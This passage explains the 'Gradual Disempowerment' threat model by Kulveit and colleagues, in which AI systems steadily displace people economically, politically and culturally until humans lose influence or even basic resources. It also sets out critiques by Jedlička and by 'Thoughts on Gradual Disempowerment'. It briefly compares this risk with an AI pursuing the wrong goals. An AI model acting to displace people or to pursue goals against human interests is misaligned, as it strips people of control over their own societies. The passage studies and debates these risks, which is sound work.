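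These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

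Depending on people for information is part of this protection. A company that needs customers' opinions or experts' judgement has a reason to listen to them. AI judges, automated laboratories and agents that learn from one another each remove some of that reason, even if they are all useful and nobody intends any harm. Managers can weaken the protection just by continuing to choose the cheaper source of information, without any AI deciding that people are worth less than the resources they use.

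But being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Colonial mine owners needed their workers and still treated them badly. And people don't always lose their rights when others stop needing their work. Pensioners, for example, keep their incomes because laws and votes protect them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those laws come from states that still need most of their other citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for treating technology as the main driver of history. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the danger but not feedback that would slow it, and they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money. The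 expectation that AI will displace people could therefore cause major conflict before many have been displaced.

It is fair to criticise Kulveit and colleagues for giving conflict little attention, but they do discuss whether people would notice the danger and organise against it. They think people might fail because the economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. Opposition could change the outcome, as Jedlička says, but it isn't certain to succeed.

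*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that gradual disempowerment could happen but guesses that it is about ten times less likely to cause catastrophe than a small group seizing extreme power or an AI pursuing the wrong goals. It also objects that handing decisions to aligned AI systems could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appeared. Their ability to do so depends partly on timing. Strikes and boycotts work while companies still need workers and customers, so people would have to notice the problem and agree on a response before that need had largely gone.
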